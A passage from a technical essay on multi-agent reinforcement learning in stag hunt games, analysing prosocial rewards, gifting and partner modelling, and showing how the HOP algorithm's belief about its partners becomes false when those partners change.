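| −10 | 1.4% | 19.5% | 58.0% |

One prosocial agent makes a large difference, and the selfish partner benefits too. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs with policy gradient on these payoffs, varying S, and found that one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. The calculation gives a larger difference between one and two, perhaps because the starting policies of the agents they trained were not spread evenly over all possibilities.

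Their theorem states that the basin of stag grows with either agent's α, and that above some level of α in one agent, stag is the only end point. That level is

α* = (P − S) / (T − S),

where the threshold reaches zero. Beyond it, the prosocial agent prefers stag whatever its partner does, and a partner that learns will find that its own best reply is stag.

How much prosociality this takes depends on T. In the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0), α* is 1/3. But when T = P, α* is 1, so the agent must disregard its own payoff. Even then, it is indifferent between stag and hare if its partner never hunts stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-by-two experiments use T = P and α = 1/2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that pairs will settle on stag, and some ended on hare.

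This is because when T = P, a lone stag hunter does its partner no good, so caring about the partner can't justify the hunter's loss. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, face the same limit with contracts under which players exchange fixed shares of their rewards. In their stag hunt example, stag is never worse than hare once each player gives away one third of its reward, which corresponds to α = 1/3. But they require every act of cooperation to raise the group's total payoff, and a lone hunt with T = P lowers it.

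Guilt doesn't solve the problem either. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), an agent loses reward when its partner earns less than the agent thinks the partner expected. If the partner expects more than P and the weight on guilt exceeds (P − S)/(T − P), both-stag becomes the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. This threshold grows without limit as T approaches P.

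### Why the grid is harder

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained neural networks on the grid for 200,000 episodes. They also tried three other games in which agents choose between a safe policy and a better one that needs two agents. Prosocial rewards generally helped, but giving them to only one agent made little difference in the grid stag hunt.

They trace this to exploration. Untrained agents move more or less at random, so they meet the stag alone far more often than together. If the two agents' positions are random and independent, then when one is on the stag's square, the other is there too only one time in 25. An agent that steps on the stag therefore gains 5 × 1/25 = 0.2 on average from joint catches and loses 24/25 of the penalty from lone encounters. If the penalty is more than about 0.21, the agent learns to stay away. An agent with α = 1/2 receives only half of its own penalty, which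 raises the limit to about 0.42, still far below the 5 points each agent gets from a joint catch.

The stag's pursuit adds another difficulty, because the agent being chased is the one most likely to meet the stag, and the other agent must then happen to reach the same square at the same moment. Even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag in these conditions. If both agents are prosocial, each also shares its partner's loss, which gives it another reason to join a partner that has met the stag.

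One prosocial agent did help in another game, Harvest. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point for itself, but if it waits until the plant matures, both agents get 2. Agents that wander at random often step on mature plants, so they discover the better outcome. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

The stag's behaviour can change the outcome even when the payoffs stay the same. When the stag ran away, Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents never learned to hunt it, because they were so unlikely to step on it together. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) studied this systematically in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, using eight versions of the five-by-five grid. The versions varied whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or moved at random. Each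 agent received 25 for a joint catch, 2 for a plant and −1 for encountering the stag alone. Each episode ended once both agents had received some reward.

Independent learners mostly hunted in all four versions with a stag that followed the agents, but collected plants almost exclusively in three of the four with a randomly moving stag. Yasir and colleagues attribute this to complexity, which they say leads agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium. However, their payoffs give p* = 3/26, or about 0.12, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is stag. They also measured what trained hunters and foragers earned against each other in the three versions where learners failed to coordinate on stag, and those averages give a p* between about 0.11 and 0.19. With p* this low, an agent would prefer plants only if it thought its partner was very unlikely to hunt.

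A better explanation than distrust is that the agents rarely discovered how to catch the stag together. Yasir and colleagues also used a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward. It had no partner to distrust, yet it failed in the same three versions. The amount of randomness does not explain the pattern either. Agents mostly hunted the stag when all the starting places were random but the stag followed them, and failed when only the stag's movement was random. It remains unclear why agents learned to hunt a randomly moving stag when its starting place was random and theirs were fixed.

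Twelve times as much training with tuned settings didn't help, but temporarily changing the rewards did. Yasir and colleagues first trained the agents with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step. When they restored the original rewards, the agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than foragers do. As with Tang and colleagues' reward randomisation, agents can learn to hunt together under altered rewards and continue after the original rewards return.

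Some grids make the joint outcome easy to find. In the nine-by-nine grid of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, agents pick up a stag or hare resource by walking over it and receive a payoff when they later interact. Two agents carrying stag can easily meet by chance because they don't have to reach a moving animal at the same moment. Learners in this grid reached the stag outcome without shared rewards unless they were highly risk-averse.

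Another option is to give the agents more information while they train. Many algorithms train a policy with the help of a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested critics that receive joint information about the agents in a grid stag hunt, where at least two agents next to a stag must use a catch action at the same time. Agents trained with these critics learned to hunt well from less experience. They also scored higher on average with every type of partner that the algorithm did not control, though for one type the difference could be chance. However, this training is no longer decentralised.

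### More than two hunters

Peysakhovich and Lerer also put five agents on a network. Each agent chose one action and played it in the two-by-two game with all its neighbours. In a star network, four agents are linked only to a fifth in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt stag, because every other agent's payoff depended on it alone. When all five were linked to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

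The weak-link game was harder still. Each of five players chooses an effort e from 0 to 5 and receives A × (the lowest effort in the group) − e, where A is a multiplier. If A is above 1, any effort level that all five share is an equilibrium, and everyone does best when all choose 5. Coordination on the best equilibrium remained poor even when Peysakhovich and Lerer made all five players prosocial and set A high.

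Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the players begin by choosing at random. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 helps only if the other four all choose 5, which has a 1 in 1,296 chance of happening. A selfish player therefore gains from the extra effort only if the multiplier A is above 1,296. For a player that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, a unit of effort subtracts 0.6 rather than 1. This lowers the required multiplier to about 780, but it doesn't make the other four more likely to choose 5.

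Language models can fail at this game too. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, never coordinated efficiently before optimisation. The optimisation method GEPA raised OLMo-7B's rate of efficient coordination to 99.5 per cent but left Qwen3-4B's at zero.

### Paying the partner

A designer can also let selfish agents give each other rewards, instead of building concern for the partner into each agent's reward. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) gave each agent four actions: stag or hare, each with or without a gift of 10 points from its own reward to its partner's. Within a single round, giving always lowers the giver's reward, so no agent gives at equilibrium. The game therefore keeps its two original equilibria, and gifts can only affect which of them the agents reach.

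Wang and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action, on the payoffs R = 2 and T = P = 1. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs that ended with everyone hunting stag.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, S = −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Two agents, S = −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Two agents, S = −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three agents, S = −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
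| Four agents, S = −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two agents, ten rounds, S = −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone carried the largest penalty. The small drop at S = −2 could be due to chance, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs ended up hunting hare.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit as insurance, with a gift offsetting what the partner risks by hunting stag. They support this with a calculation in which both agents follow exact gradients and gifts enlarge the basin of stag. But insurance can't explain that growth, because the partner receives the gift whichever action it chooses. The gift therefore raises the value of all the partner's actions equally and doesn't change the direction in which the partner learns.

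The gift does change how the giver learns. Suppose S = −6 and the partner hunts stag 60 per cent of the time. The agent chooses stag without a gift 35 per cent of the time, hare without a gift 15 per cent, and each of the two giving actions 25 per cent. Leaving aside any gifts the agent receives, stag without a gift yields −1.2 on average and hare without a gift yields 1. The agent's own gifts lower its average payoff to −5.3, so both of these actions do better than its average. The gradient reinforces each action in proportion to how often the agent already chooses it, so the agent's preference score for stag without a gift rises at a rate of 1.44, and its score for hare without a gift at only 0.95. If the agent had no giving actions, it would move towards hare.

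Gifts that reduce the giver's own reward thus strengthen whichever choice the agent already favours. Where hunting stag alone carries a large penalty, nearly all pairs would end on hare without gifts, so the gifts can do little harm and may help some pairs reach stag. The effect fades as the agents stop giving, and it won't always last long enough to bring a pair into stag's basin of attraction.

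The insurance explanation is more plausible for the deep Q-networks. A lone hunter that loses 6 and happens to receive 10 records a gain of 4, which may look better than actions it has barely tried. This would also explain Wang and colleagues' finding that larger penalties require larger gifts.

A gift gives the partner a direct reason to hunt the stag if it depends on what the partner does. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that give more to partners whose latest action raised the giver's own expected reward. It tests them on an eight-by-eight grid where a hare is worth 1, the hunters of a stag share 10, and each agent leaves after its first catch. The agents came close to the maximum total of 20 while giving each partner only about 7 per cent of their rewards on average. This test is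 milder than those on the other grids because a lone hunter loses time but receives no penalty.

Agents did worse when Kong and colleagues trained them on the whole group's reward. An agent that left early missed its share of later catches, so these agents tended to put off hunting until the last few steps, when it was often too late to coordinate. Sharing all rewards can therefore reduce cooperation if the rules give agents a reason to wait.

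### When the partner does not learn

Wang and colleagues object that prosocial rewards require someone who can force agents to value each other's rewards. This is less of a problem for a designer who changes only their own agent, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem, but that agent still needs access to its partner's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) avoid this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply the same predictor to its partner's observations and actions.

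In three games other than the stag hunt, the best of these agents outperformed ordinary learners, and in two of those games they matched agents that saw their partners' true rewards. The method may be less reliable in a stag hunt. Mohamed and colleagues note that an agent predicts poorly for events it rarely experiences. An agent that has learned to avoid the stag has little experience to help it judge how much its partner loses by hunting alone.

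Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge other drawbacks. If an agent has little influence on its partner's payoff, including that payoff in its own reward mostly adds noise and slows learning. In games that are not stag hunts, a partner may take advantage of a prosocial agent. Even in the stag hunt, they write, an agent does better to be selfish if its partner doesn't adapt enough to learn stag.

The two-by-two game shows how much an agent can lose this way. With R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −2, suppose the partner hunts stag half the time and never changes. A prosocial agent with α = 1/2 has a threshold of 0.375, so it hunts stag and earns 0 on average, while a selfish agent would take hare and earn 1. If the partner only hunts hare, both the prosocial and the selfish agent take hare, because even the prosocial agent's threshold is above zero.

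With the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues, the same α is above α*, so one prosocial agent is enough to get a learning partner to hunt stag. But if its partner always hunts hare, the prosocial agent will keep hunting stag alone indefinitely. It then earns 0 and its partner earns 3, whereas both would earn 1 if it hunted hare. More training won't correct this, because the agent learns from the average of the two payoffs, which is 1.5 when it hunts stag alone and 1 when it hunts hare.

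## Four hunters with models of one another: how the false belief forms

A selfish agent can avoid that loss if it recognises in time that its partner only hunts hare. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an algorithm for this, HOP (Hierarchical Opponent modeling and Planning). HOP infers what each partner is hunting, predicts how the partner will move and plans the agent's own moves around those predictions. It stores its expectation about each partner as an explicit probability, so we can trace step by step how self-play produces a false belief.

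### One stag or two

Four agents share a grid with stags and hares. At each step, an agent can stay put, move one square or hunt an animal in its own square. One agent can catch a hare alone, for a reward of 1. A stag gives a reward of 10, but at least two agents in its square must hunt it at the same step, and they split the reward evenly. After a catch, the hunters and the animal leave the grid. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. An agent that hunts a stag alone loses time but receives no penalty. The agents can't communicate or see one another's network parameters, so learning is decentralised.

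Huang and colleagues used two versions of this game, each with four hares. In the version with one stag, once two agents catch it, only hares are left for the other two. The version with two stags has enough stags for everyone, but the episode ends five steps after the first catch. An agent that grabs a nearby hare can therefore end the episode before the others have reached a stag.

With one stag, each hunter's share is 5 if two agents catch it, 3.33 if three do and 2.5 if all four do. Everyone hunting stag is stable, because an agent that switched to hare would get 1 instead of 2.5. Everyone hunting hare is stable too, because nobody can catch the stag alone. The group would earn the most if two agents took the stag and two took hares, for a total of 12 instead of 10. But this arrangement is not stable, because a hare hunter that joined the stag hunters in time would get 3.33 instead of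 1.

The rewards suggest that stag is the risk-dominant choice, although Huang and colleagues give that label to hare. Suppose each of an agent's three partners independently hunts stag with probability 1/2, and everyone who sets out for the stag gets a share. Hunting stag then gives an average reward of 3.4, against 1 for hare. If the stag is still shared this way, hunting it is the better choice whenever each partner's probability of doing so is above about 7 per cent. The true threshold is higher, because hunters have to be in the same square at the same step and late arrivals get nothing. Still, Huang and colleagues found that stag was more rewarding if at least one partner also hunted it, and the probability of that is 7/8 when each partner hunts stag with probability 1/2.

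### How HOP chooses a move

HOP assigns each partner one of two goals, stag or hare, which the designer defines in advance. A partner's goal at any moment is whichever of the two it will reach first, regardless of what it intends. An agent that runs for the only stag, arrives too late and settles for a hare therefore counts as having had the goal hare.

During an episode, the agent watches each partner and updates its belief about that partner's goal with Bayes' rule:

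b(K, t + 1, g) = b(K, t, g) × Pr(a | s, g) / Z₁.

Here K is the number of the episode, t is the step within it, and g is a goal. b(K, t, g) is the agent's belief at step t of episode K that this partner has goal g. At that step, the grid is in state s and the partner takes action a. Pr(a | s, g) is the agent's estimate of the probability that a partner with goal g would take action a in state s. Dividing by Z₁ makes the beliefs in the two goals add up to 1.

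Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each goal and sees its partner step towards the stag. If it thinks a stag hunter would take that step with probability 0.6 and a hare hunter with probability 0.2, its belief in stag rises to 0.75. A second step of the same kind raises it to 0.9. But if the stag and the nearest hare lie in the same direction, both kinds of hunter are equally likely to take the step, and the belief doesn't change. The agent then relies on the belief it brought into the episode.

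That starting belief comes from another rule, which HOP applies after every episode:

b(K, 0, g) = [h × b(K − 1, 0, g) + (1 − h) × I(K − 1, g)] / Z₂.

I(K − 1, g) is 1 if the partner's goal in the previous episode was g, and 0 otherwise. The horizon weight h, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts, and Z₂ again makes the beliefs add up to 1. The rule is a weighted average of the partner's past goals in which recent episodes count for more. Huang and colleagues set h to 0.99 in self-play, so the latest episode has 1 per cent of the weight and the last 69 together have about half. For tests with new partners they lowered h to 0.95, so an episode's influence halves about every 14 episodes.

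A neural network computes Pr(a | s, g), the probability of each action given the grid and a goal. HOP trains it on records of partners' actions, labelled with the goals the partners turned out to have. Training minimises the average of −log Pr(a | s, g), which raises the probabilities of the actions that partners took.

To choose a move, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates possible futures and focuses mostly on the promising ones. The agent first samples a goal for each partner from its current beliefs. It then runs 200 search iterations in which the partners move as the network predicts for those goals. It repeats this eight times with newly sampled goals, combines the estimated values of each action, and is most likely to choose the action with the highest value.

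If a hunter believes each partner will choose stag with probability 0.9, this search almost never samples the case in which the hunter is left alone with the stag. The chance of drawing hare for all three partners is 0.1³, or one in 1,000, and the chance of this happening at least once in eight draws is less than 1 per cent.

Another neural network guides the search. It suggests which actions to try first from the current state, and it estimates the reward still to come from states where the simulation stops. HOP trains the network so that its suggestions match the results of earlier searches and its estimates match the rewards that followed in actual episodes.

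### What the agents learned in self-play

Huang and colleagues compared HOP with several other algorithms, each time training four agents of the same kind together. Direct-OM is a version of HOP that predicts partners' actions directly from the grid, without inferring their goals. A3C is an ordinary policy-gradient method. The table shows what each kind of agent learned.

| Algorithm | How it learns | With one stag | With two stags |
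|---|---|---|---|
| HOP | Infers partners' goals and plans | Stag | Stag |
| Direct-OM | Plans, but predicts actions without goals | Stag | Stag |
| Prosocial A3C | A3C with rewards shared among the agents | Stag, with a lower reward than HOP | Stag, but tends to delay |
| LOLA | Anticipates its partners' next learning update | Swings between stag and hare | Stag |
| Social influence | Earns a bonus for influencing partners' actions | Mostly hare | Stag |
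| A3C | Learns from its own reward alone | Mostly hare | Stag |

The two versions probably differ more in how easily agents discover the joint hunt than in how much they distrust each other, as on the grids of Peysakhovich and Lerer and of Yasir and colleagues. An untrained agent standing on a hare and picking one of its six actions at random will catch it one time in six. Two untrained agents standing on the stag will both use the hunt action only one time in 36, and they must first happen to meet there. A second stag gives them more chances to meet.

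HOP and direct-OM simulate the game as they search, so they can find the reward for hunting together before the agents have ever received it. The other algorithms have no simulator, so their agents must first happen to catch a stag together. HOP's success with one stag is therefore weak evidence that inferring goals leads agents to hunt stag, particularly since direct-OM also learned to hunt stag without inferring goals.

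Once HOP agents hunt stag, their expectations of one another can be very useful. Huang and colleagues describe an episode, from a variant that always ran for 30 steps, in which three agents started two steps from a stag while the fourth was alone in the opposite corner. The three could have shared the nearby stag for 3.33 each. Instead, one of them crossed the grid to hunt another stag with the fourth agent, which had passed up a nearby hare, and all four received 5.

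The agent that left gave up a safe 3.33 for a chance of 5. Ignoring any hare it could still have caught, it needed to be at least two-thirds sure that the fourth agent would hunt stag. With a belief of 0.9, leaving is worth 4.5 on average. If the fourth agent had only hunted hare, the agent that left would have crossed the grid and missed both stags.

### How a correct belief becomes false

Suppose a training partner hunts stag in 90 per cent of episodes. With h = 0.99, the agent's starting belief moves 1 per cent of the way towards 1 after each episode in which the partner hunts stag, and 1 per cent of the way towards 0 after each in which it hunts hare. If the belief is b, the average change per episode is 0.01 × (0.9 − b), so the belief tends to rise when it is below 0.9 and fall when it is above, and it settles near 0.9. Starting from 0.5, it reaches 0.75 on average after 100 episodes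 and 0.88 after 300. From then on it typically differs from 0.9 by about 0.02.

This belief is correct, because the agent learned it by observing a partner that does hunt stag nine times out of ten. Now an experimenter replaces the partner with one that only hunts hare. At the start of the next episode, the agent's belief is still 0.9, but the new partner's chance of hunting stag is 0. The belief is now false because it describes the old partner, and the rule has no step that resets it when the partner is replaced.

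In tests by Huang and colleagues, HOP agents at first believed that each hare-only partner was more likely to hunt stag than hare, because they had mostly seen stag hunting in self-play. They corrected this belief as they interacted.

HOP's weighted average discounts past episodes at a constant rate, so after a few hundred episodes further self-play doesn't make the starting belief any harder to change. This makes the error easier to correct than it would be in an agent that simply counts past choices. *The Price of Paranoia* uses the same kind of average for two agents in a repeated stag hunt, updating it after each round, and that estimate would also settle near whatever the training partner usually does.

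HOP belongs to an older family of methods in which an agent keeps a belief over a fixed set of partner types. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, 2015) shows that an agent's initial beliefs can significantly affect its payoffs even in the long term. It also considers the case where the types themselves are inaccurate. A hare-only partner fits one of HOP's two types well, so HOP only needs to shift its belief to that type. A partner that wanders at random fits neither type, so no belief over the two goals would describe it correctly.

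The error in HOP's old belief is large, but erasing that belief might not be enough to stop the agent from hunting stag among hare-only partners. An agent with no experience of its partners, starting the first episode with a belief of 0.5 about each of the three, would still be far above the simplified threshold of 7 per cent, so it would have reason to try the stag first in this game.

### Why self-play does not reveal the error

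During self-play, what the agent sees keeps confirming its belief. Game theorists call a similar situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player chooses its best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. If the players repeat the equilibrium, none of them "ever observes play that contradicts his beliefs". They may still be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never come up.

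Levine and Fudenberg describe mistakes about the same opponents in unfamiliar situations, whereas HOP is mistaken about unfamiliar partners in an ordinary situation. But in both cases, more of the same experience won't correct the mistake. An agent could play a million more episodes with its training partners and learn nothing about how often a stranger hunts stag.

A HOP agent's beliefs about its training partners also depend on its own behaviour. Those partners hunt stag partly because they expect the agent to join them. HOP doesn't model what its partners expect of it, so it treats their 90 per cent as a fact about them rather than the result of mutual adjustment. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes players who evaluate an action they don't take using beliefs they formed under the action they do take, because they have no experience of the alternative.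 A HOP agent that has nearly always hunted stag likewise has little evidence of what its partners would do if it stopped.

Training scores don't reveal a poor belief either, because an error doesn't lower the agent's payoff if the estimate stays on the right side of the threshold p*. Huang and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for a two-player version of HOP. If p* is 0.07 and the partner hunts stag 90 per cent of the time, any estimate above 0.07 leads to the right choice, so self-play gives an agent almost no reason to prefer an accurate belief to a very inaccurate one. If the partner hunts only hare, the estimate must be below 0.07 for the agent to choose correctly.

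An experiment with two stags supports this. Huang and colleagues removed parts of HOP and trained each version in self-play.

| Version | Normalised self-play score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full HOP | 0.977 | 0.012 |
| No update between episodes | 0.971 | 0.015 |
| No update within episodes | 0.974 | 0.012 |
| Direct-OM | 0.942 | 0.015 |

Without the update between episodes, agents start every episode with a belief of 0.5 in each goal, however often their partners have hunted stag. They still scored almost the same as full HOP, so the scores alone can't be used to tell which agents had learned their partners' habits. Beliefs may still matter in self-play, because Huang and colleagues kept at least one of the two updates in every version that inferred goals, and agents could use it to make up for the loss of the other. The gap between HOP and direct-OM is larger, but with ten runs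 of each it could still be due to chance.

HOP has a partner model by design, but agents that must learn to recognise their partners may never do so if training gives them no reason to. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. They trained agents whose networks had memory but no separate partner model. Some trained with partners that worked at different speeds on two tasks, and others with a single unchanging partner. Agents in both groups could decide which task their partner did.

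The agents that had trained with varied partners made more soup with partners they had not met. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict a partner's speed from the agents' memory, and these were more accurate for the agents with varied training. But the classifiers did much worse on agents that had met the full range of partners but could not influence which task those partners did. Knowing a partner's speed was less useful to these agents because they could do less about it.

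Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that the variety of training partners also affects whether agents learn to cooperate. Their agents played a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to infer from their partner's moves what kind of partner it was. Agents learned to cooperate with each other when half of their training episodes were against another learner and half were against fixed strategies drawn at random. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that were told who their partner was and so did not need to infer it.

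The prisoner's dilemma rewards defection in a way that the stag hunt does not, so the second half of this finding may not carry over. In Huang and colleagues' game with two stags, agents of every kind learned to hunt together without any variety in their training. In the stag hunt too, though, an agent that only ever meets one kind of partner seems to have little reason to learn to tell partners apart.

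The general problem was known before HOP. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play agents did very well with one another in Overcooked. When paired with a model of human play, they did much worse than agents designed for that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. HOP's explicit belief makes it easier to identify one cause of such a failure.

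### Bias outside the explicit belief

The network that guides HOP's search may also carry an expectation of stag from self-play, like the probability that HOP stores, because it learns from the rewards of the same episodes. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether this network is biased, so what follows is an inference from how the algorithm works.

Suppose an agent is waiting in the stag's square, where in 90 per cent of training episodes a partner arrived and the two caught the stag five steps later. HOP discounts future rewards by 5 per cent per step, so the network should learn to value this position at about 0.9 × 5 × 0.95⁵, or 3.5. If all three partners only hunt hare, waiting there earns nothing, while a hare five steps away is worth 0.77.

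Now suppose the agent already believes, correctly, that its partners are hunting hares, so every goal it samples for them is hare. If the simulation stops before the outcome is clear, the search still relies on the network's estimate. The network receives the state of the grid but not the partners' sampled goals, so its estimate may be close to 3.5. The search could then favour waiting for the stag even though every sampled goal is hare.

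It is hard to say how often this would happen. Simulated partners would move towards the hares, and the network might have learned that a stag is worth less when nobody is near it. The search could also continue until the partners had caught their hares and left the agent alone. But 200 iterations are too few to try every sequence of even three moves by an agent with six actions, so many estimates come from states where the hunt is still undecided. The network's influence on which actions the search tries first is probably less harmful, because it fades as the search goes on.

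The network that predicts partners' moves may be biased too. If its training partners rarely aimed for hares, it has few examples of hare hunting. When there is only one stag, some of those examples may come from agents that ran for the stag and settled for a hare after others had caught it. Because HOP labels each agent's whole path with the goal it eventually reached, the network could learn that hare hunters often start by walking towards the stag. The agent would then infer less than it should from the first moves of a partner that only hunts hares.

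Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Off-Belief Learning* that self-play policies can rely implicitly on "fragile assumptions about other agents' actions" and fail with people or independently trained agents. In their method, an agent learns as if all past actions came from a fixed policy, such as random play, while assuming that future actions will follow the policy it is learning. This prevents it from reading private conventions into its partner's past moves. The method would probably not correct an expectation that others will hunt stag, however, because the agent would still plan for partners that behave as it does.

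To test HOP's networks directly, an experimenter could take agents that have finished self-play, fix their belief in stag at zero, and place them among hare-only partners without further training. If the agents still went to the stag and waited, the cause would have to lie in the networks, since the explicit belief would already be correct.

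## The same hunters against partners that only hunt hare

Self-play taught HOP agents to expect every other agent to hunt stag. To test how trained agents adapted to unfamiliar partners, Huang and colleagues placed one agent at a time with three partners of a different kind for 2,400 steps. They scored it on its average reward over the last 600 steps, which gave it 1,800 steps to adapt. Every agent started with its networks from self-play, and the agents that could learn kept learning. In the hardest test, all three partners followed a fixed rule of going to the nearest hare and catching it.

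None of these partners will help an agent hunt the stag, so the best it can do is catch one hare per episode. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each agent with a reference agent trained from scratch with A3C on the same partners until it stopped improving. They scored agents on a scale where 0 is the reward from acting at random and 1 is the reference agent's reward.

The table shows how each kind of agent scored with partners that only hunt hare, and what it had learned to hunt in self-play. Direct-OM is HOP without goal inference. The scores are averages over ten runs, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.04.

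| Agent | Learned with one stag | Score | Learned with two stags | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOP | Stag | 0.51 | Stag | 0.36 |
| Direct-OM | Stag | 0.44 | Stag | 0.31 |
| LOLA | Swings between the two | 0.41 | Stag | 0.28 |
| Social influence | Mostly hare | 0.89 | Stag | 0.27 |
| A3C | Mostly hare | 1.00 | Stag | 0.25 |
| Prosocial A3C | Stag | 0.09 | Stag | 0.06 |

A3C, the simplest learner here, got a perfect score with one stag, about twice HOP's. It didn't need to adapt, because it had already learned to hunt hare in self-play, and that was the right choice with these partners. With two stags, it had learned to hunt stag in self-play, and it scored 0.25.

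The two versions of the game also differ in their rules. With two stags, the episode ends five steps after a partner catches a hare early on, so an agent that sets off towards a stag has little time to turn back. The agents that had learned to hunt stag in both versions give a rough idea of how much this matters. From the first version to the second, HOP's score fell by 0.15, direct-OM's by 0.13 and prosocial A3C's by 0.03. A3C's score fell by 0.75 and the social influence agents' by 0.62, so most of A3C's drop probably comes from the habit it had learned rather than the change in the rules.

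Prosocial A3C did worst in both versions. It trains on the group's average reward, which is already 0.75 when its three partners each catch a hare. Catching one itself adds only 0.25, so it gets little extra reward for learning to do so. Huang and colleagues attribute the large lead of HOP and direct-OM over this agent to planning. That is plausible, since direct-OM infers no goals and still scored far higher, but the agents also learned from different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

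Low scores here correspond to small losses in reward. With one stag, the reference agent earned 0.93 per episode, which means it caught a hare 93 per cent of the time. HOP's score of 0.51 corresponds to 0.47 hares per episode if a random agent never catches one, and to 0.57 if a random agent catches one in every five episodes, so HOP lost about 0.4 points per episode. Hunting hare among stag hunters loses more reward. With three partners that always went for the nearest stag, A3C scored 0.31 and HOP scored 0.74. The reference agent earned 2.73 there, so if A3C caught a hare each time, it lost about 1.7 points per episode. An agent that doesn't know what kind of partners it will meet is therefore better off favouring stag in this game, even though this guarantees a poor score with hare hunters.

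### How fast the belief falls

Huang and colleagues attribute HOP's difficulty to its false belief, which its two belief updates then correct. We can calculate how long this correction should take.

Suppose the agent starts the test by assigning a probability of 0.9 to each partner hunting stag. If a shared stag is worth 5, a hare 1 and hunting stag alone 0, stag remains the better choice until the probability it assigns to each partner falls below about 0.07.

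After each episode in which a partner hunts hare, the between-episode update multiplies the agent's starting belief about that partner by 0.95. After n such episodes, the starting belief is 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 0.07 at n = 50. If each episode lasts the full 30 steps, this takes 1,500 steps, so the correction finishes shortly before scoring begins.

HOP's recovery depends heavily on the weight of 0.95. With the 0.99 that HOP used in self-play, the same correction would take about 250 episodes, roughly three times the length of the test. Huang and colleagues chose the lower weight to speed up adaptation in this phase. HOP therefore recovered partly because its designers knew that the partners were about to change, an advantage that an agent in ordinary use would not have.

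They also caution that too low a weight could make the belief unstable, because partners' behaviour is partly random. In this game the instability would do little harm. With a weight of 0.8, the correction would take only 12 episodes, and the agent's belief about a partner that hunts stag 90 per cent of the time would typically differ from 0.9 by about 0.1, still far above 0.07.

The within-episode update is much faster. Suppose a partner takes a step that a hare hunter would take with probability 0.6 and a stag hunter with probability 0.2. Each such step cuts the odds that the partner is hunting stag to a third. The belief falls from 0.9 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and then 0.04, so five of these steps lower it as much as 50 episodes do.

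However, this correction lasts only until the episode ends. The between-episode rule starts from the agent's belief at the beginning of the last episode, not its belief at the end. The agent therefore has to work out again in each episode what its partners are hunting, though it needs fewer steps as its starting belief improves.

| Hare episodes seen so far | Starting belief in stag | Clear steps needed to fall below 0.07 |
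|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0 |

In real episodes, some steps give the agent no information, and it may be walking away from the hares while it waits for clearer evidence. With two stags, a delay of three steps can make it miss the meal.

Huang and colleagues tested the two updates separately in the version with two stags. Without the between-episode update, the agent starts every episode with a belief of 0.5 and, by the same arithmetic, needs three clear steps. It scored 0.31 with hare-only partners, compared with 0.36 for full HOP. Without the within-episode update, it scored 0.34. The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, so chance could account for both differences, and either update alone seems to do nearly as well as both.

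### What the belief leaves unexplained

Full HOP's 0.36 is still far below 1. The false belief could explain the gap if it lasted into the scored part of the test, which depends on how often the between-episode update runs. The paper is ambiguous about this. Its equation defines the update between one episode and the next, but its pseudocode lists the update straight after a step that runs only at certain intervals, and can be read as applying that condition to both. The table compares three readings, assuming 30-step episodes and a starting belief of 0.9.

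| When the update runs | Updates by step 1,800 | Starting belief at step 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| After every episode | 60 | 0.04 |
| Every 200 steps, the interval set for the test | 9 | 0.57 |
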